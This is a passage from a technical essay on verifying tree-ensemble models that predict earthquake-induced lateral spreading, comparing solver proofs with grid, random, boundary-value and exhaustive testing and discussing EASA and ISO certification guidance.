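The result also depended on where the grid points happened to fall. A grid with 201 points per feature instead of 200 would have included a distance of 2.5004 km, which is inside the strip. So would a grid with only 26 points per feature, or 457,000 in total, which is smaller than any Kumar tried. At that distance, one of the small grid's points has groundwater at 1.73 m, a slope of zero and a PGA of 0.33 g. The solver's counterexample has groundwater at 1.73 m, a distance of 2.501 km, a slope of 0.05% and a PGA of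 0.33 g, so the small grid would very probably have found the violation.

Random points avoid the alignment problem because they are not limited to 200 different distances. Where the premise holds, the strip takes up 5 m of the 790 m range in distance and 0.05 of the 10.5 percentage points in slope. At most about one random point in 33,000 therefore hits it, and fewer do if the violation covers only some groundwater depths and PGA values. In the best case, 100,000 points would have a 95% chance of at least one hit. Testing them at the speed of Kumar's largest grid would take about a hundredth of a second. Even spread over the whole domain, 1.6 billion random points would hit the strip up to 960 times.

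Software testers also try values just on either side of each limit in a requirement, a technique called boundary-value analysis. For rule C, a tester would set the distance just above 2.5 km, combine it with the lowest and highest slope and PGA values that the premise allows, and test each combination at a range of groundwater depths. With 200 depths, this takes 800 runs. It could find the violation at once, since the solver's counterexample lies 1 m past the limit.

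The strip matters little for engineering. If it is the whole violation, moving the limit from 2.5 to 2.505 km would make the model satisfy rule C, and 2.5 km was already a generous limit. The unconstrained EBM has a more serious fault, since it breaks rule C at 2.52 km and rule D at 2.72 km, and a 5 m shift would not fix either. Kumar reports no grid test of that model, and the solver took 1,331 s on its rule C query, about seven times as long as the largest XGBoost grid took.

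Sampling was enough to refute rule B for the unconstrained XGBoost models, because the prediction fell somewhere in every sampled sweep. But sampling can't prove that a rule is never violated, which the solver did for some of the rules on the constrained models. If a grid had found no violations on those models, its output would have looked the same as that of the five grids that missed the strip.

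### One test point per cell

A finite test becomes a proof if it includes a point from every cell, because the score is constant within a cell. A program can build such a test in three steps:

1. For each feature, list the thresholds of all the trees, the limits in the rule and the ends of the domain, in increasing order.
2. Choose one value between each pair of neighbours in the list.
3. Run the model on every combination of these values that meets the premise.

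For rule B, the program compares each cell's score with the score of the cell with the next higher PGA. The rule holds if the score never decreases from one cell to the next.

This test runs the deployed model instead of an SMT translation of it, so a misread leaf weight or a solver bug cannot affect the result. It also includes the library's rounding of the score. The test program needs to read only the thresholds from the trees.

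The difficulty with an exhaustive test is the number of cells. The 2,280 splits in Kumar's main model make at most about 10¹¹ cells, which would take about three and a half hours to check at the speed of his largest grid. Rule C applies to only 2% of the domain, so its share of the cells would take about four minutes if the thresholds were evenly spread. An exhaustive test is therefore a realistic alternative to the solver for this model.

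With more features, it soon stops being realistic. The table assumes the same 2,280 splits, divided evenly among the features, and the same speed:

| Features | Most cells possible | Time to test one point in each |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.1 × 10¹¹ | 3.4 hours |
| 5 | 2.0 × 10¹³ | 27 days |
| 6 | 3.1 × 10¹⁵ | 11 years |
| 8 | 4.5 × 10¹⁹ | 160,000 years |

Ahmad and colleagues got answers in an average of 15 s for a model with 784 features because a solver does not have to check the cells one by one.

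### What random tests can establish

A random test that finds no violation still limits how common violations can be. Suppose a model breaks a rule on a fraction $p$ of inputs. The chance that $n$ independent random inputs all pass is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% confidence limit:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05\approx 3.00$. After 3,000 tests without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the model breaks the rule on less than 0.1% of inputs.

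The limit applies only to the population from which the tester drew the inputs. Testing random sites from Christchurch gives no limit for another city. Testing random points in a box limits the share of the box's volume that breaks the rule, not the share of real sites that break it.

The formula also requires random inputs, which a grid does not provide. If the formula applied to Kumar's largest grid, finding no violation would limit the failures to about 2 × 10⁻⁹ of the domain. But the strip may cover up to 6 × 10⁻⁷ of the domain, about 300 times as much.

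Real sites provide too few tests for a rule about rare conditions. Only four training sites meet the premise of rule C. Even if they were an independent random sample and the model passed on all four, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate would be $1-0.05^{1/4}$, or 53%. Testing the rule properly requires generated inputs, which are possible because a rule test needs only site descriptions, not a record of how the ground behaved.

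Accuracy is a different matter. It depends on what happened at real sites, so no proof about the trees can establish it, but a random test can. With $m$ independent test sites, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, gives 95% confidence that the true accuracy is no more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2m}}$$

below the measured accuracy. For Kumar's 1,459 test sites, this is 3.2 percentage points. The unconstrained XGBoost model, which scored 82.5%, should therefore be right for at least 79.3% of sites like those in the dataset.

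### Letting a solver choose the tests

Some methods use a solver to find good test inputs without attempting a proof. Sharma and Wehrheim describe one, called verification-based testing, in *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models*. It checks whether a prediction can fall as chosen features rise, and it works even if the tester cannot see inside the model:

1. Run the model on a set of inputs, most of them random, and train a single decision tree to imitate its answers.
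2. Have Z3 search this tree for a pair of inputs that breaks the monotonicity rule.
3. Generate more pairs by forbidding a value in the solver's answer, or by reversing one of the conditions on a path through the tree.
4. Run the real model on every pair. If one breaks the rule, stop and report it.
5. If none does, add the real model's answers to the training data, retrain the tree and return to step 2.

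Every violation the method reports is real, because the method has checked it on the model itself. An unsat answer proves only that the tree that imitates the model is monotone. For 7 of the 90 models in the experiments, the solver found no counterexample in the first tree, so the method had nothing to test.

The 90 models came from nine learning algorithms and ten datasets. Sharma and Wehrheim compared their method with adaptive random testing, which spreads its test pairs as far apart as possible, and with property-based testing, which generates random inputs to test a stated property.

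| Method | Models with a detected violation |
|---|---|
| Verification-based testing | 68 |
| Adaptive random testing | 58 |
| Property-based testing | 42 |

The new method was also faster on every model, but it missed nine models that at least one of the other methods caught. All nine came from two datasets on which the models were inaccurate and a single tree seems to have approximated them poorly. Each method could try only about 1,000 test cases, very few when a program can run millions of inputs per second, so a larger random test might have narrowed the gap.

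Ten of the models came from LightGBM with monotone constraints, so they should have had no violations. Verification-based testing found violations in two of them, while the other two methods found none. This gives engineers reason to check a constrained model instead of trusting the training option. But LightGBM models are tree ensembles, so anyone with access to the trees could encode them directly and get a definite answer for all ten. Testing through an imitation of the model is worth using when the trees are not available or the model isn't a tree ensemble.

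### Conditions that favour one or the other

A proof is most valuable when a failure would be rare but serious. Gisolfi (2022), in *Model-Centric Verification of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a low error rate shows how often a model fails but not in what way. He adds that over a long mission, such as running life support in a deep-space habitat, even an unlikely failure has many opportunities to occur. By the $3/n$ limit, a tester needs 300,000 random tests without a failure to be 95% confident that a model will break a rule less than once on average in 100,000 uses. Those tests must all be drawn from the conditions in which people will use the model.

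Someone also has to be able to write the rule down. Gisolfi concentrates on mistakes that a person would easily avoid, which are often simple enough to state as a formula. One example is predicting lateral spreading on flat, weakly shaken ground kilometres from a river. He leaves ordinary misclassification out of his list of critical errors because people also get hard cases wrong. A formula over four features cannot settle whether the ground at a particular site will spread.

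SMT queries stay manageable when the model has few features and a moderate number of trees. The model should also be stable, because every retraining requires new proofs. A 20-minute query hardly matters if a city retrains its model once a year, but if the model changes after every new record, its proofs may be out of date before the solver finishes.

Testing is the better choice when the trees are unavailable, for example because a company sells predictions but keeps the model secret. It is also better when the inputs go through processing that no one can write as a tractable formula. Suppose a simulation calculates PGA from an earthquake's magnitude and location, and the rule is that a larger magnitude must not lower the predicted risk. A solver would need the simulation as part of the formula, but a tester can run the simulation and the model together. For very large ensembles, the solver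 may run out of time, while a random test of any size still gives an upper limit on the failure rate.

Claims about a whole system need tests too. The distance recorded for one Christchurch site didn't account for a small stream nearby, and only comparing the record with the site itself could reveal that.

Many projects will need both a proof and a test. In a clinical example, Gisolfi uses a solver to choose a model's alarm threshold. The solver shows how far the threshold can move to reduce false alarms before the model breaks a safety rule, and patient data show how many false alarms remain at that setting.

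### What certification guidance asks for

Kumar hopes proofs like his will become part of certifying geotechnical models before engineers use them. In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has started to set out what certifying machine learning would involve. Its *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, a concept paper that is not yet binding, lists the objectives a developer should expect to meet. It covers supervised learning in general, including tree ensembles, although many of its examples concern neural networks.

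In the paper, EASA gives a limited role to formal methods, the mathematical proof techniques that include SMT solving. It calls them promising for showing that a model is robust in adverse conditions, but "limited to local evaluations" in the current state of research. It suggests using MILP and similar tools to find inputs that cause wrong predictions, so that developers can add them to the training data. It expects formal methods to play a larger role after training, when developers convert a model to run on its final hardware and must show that the conversion has not harmed its properties.

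A physical rule would most naturally count as a requirement on the trained model's behaviour. To check such requirements, EASA recommends tests based on them, plus an analysis confirming that the tests cover every requirement. A proof that a rule holds throughout the domain would be stronger evidence than these tests. Kumar's proofs also show that formal methods can reach beyond the neighbourhood of single inputs when the model is a small tree ensemble.

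EASA also asks developers to evaluate performance with tests that cover every pair of parameters describing the operating conditions. Such tests could miss the violation of rule C, which occurs only with a particular combination of distance, slope and PGA. They can cover every pair of ranges for these features without covering that combination of three. The edge and corner cases that EASA requests for testing a model's stability would be more likely to reveal the violation.

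Another objective asks for a guaranteed limit on how much worse a model may perform in operation than in development. EASA gives a formula based on the VC dimension $d$, the largest number of points that a family of models can label in every possible way. With $N$ training records and confidence $1-\delta$, the limit on the gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{d\,\ln(2N/d)+\ln(1/\delta)}{N}}.$$

For 5,832 training sites, 95% confidence and an assumed VC dimension of 100, this gives a limit of 29 percentage points, which is far too loose to be useful. EASA acknowledges that such limits are often too large for complex models and suggests getting a limit from a large test set instead, which is how the 3.2 points above were calculated.

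For now, EASA will not accept machine learning in aircraft components with the two highest assurance levels, where a failure would have the worst consequences and proofs would be most valuable. It also excludes models that continue to learn in operation, so any model it accepts is stable enough to verify.

These objectives are becoming regulation. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI as part of rulemaking based on the concept paper. According to Aviacionaldia's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

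The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 (ISO/IEC, 2023) sets out a methodology for selecting, applying and managing formal methods to prove robustness properties of neural networks. It groups these properties under stability, sensitivity, relevance and reachability. Its scope does not include tree ensembles, even though they are often easier to verify exactly than neural networks.
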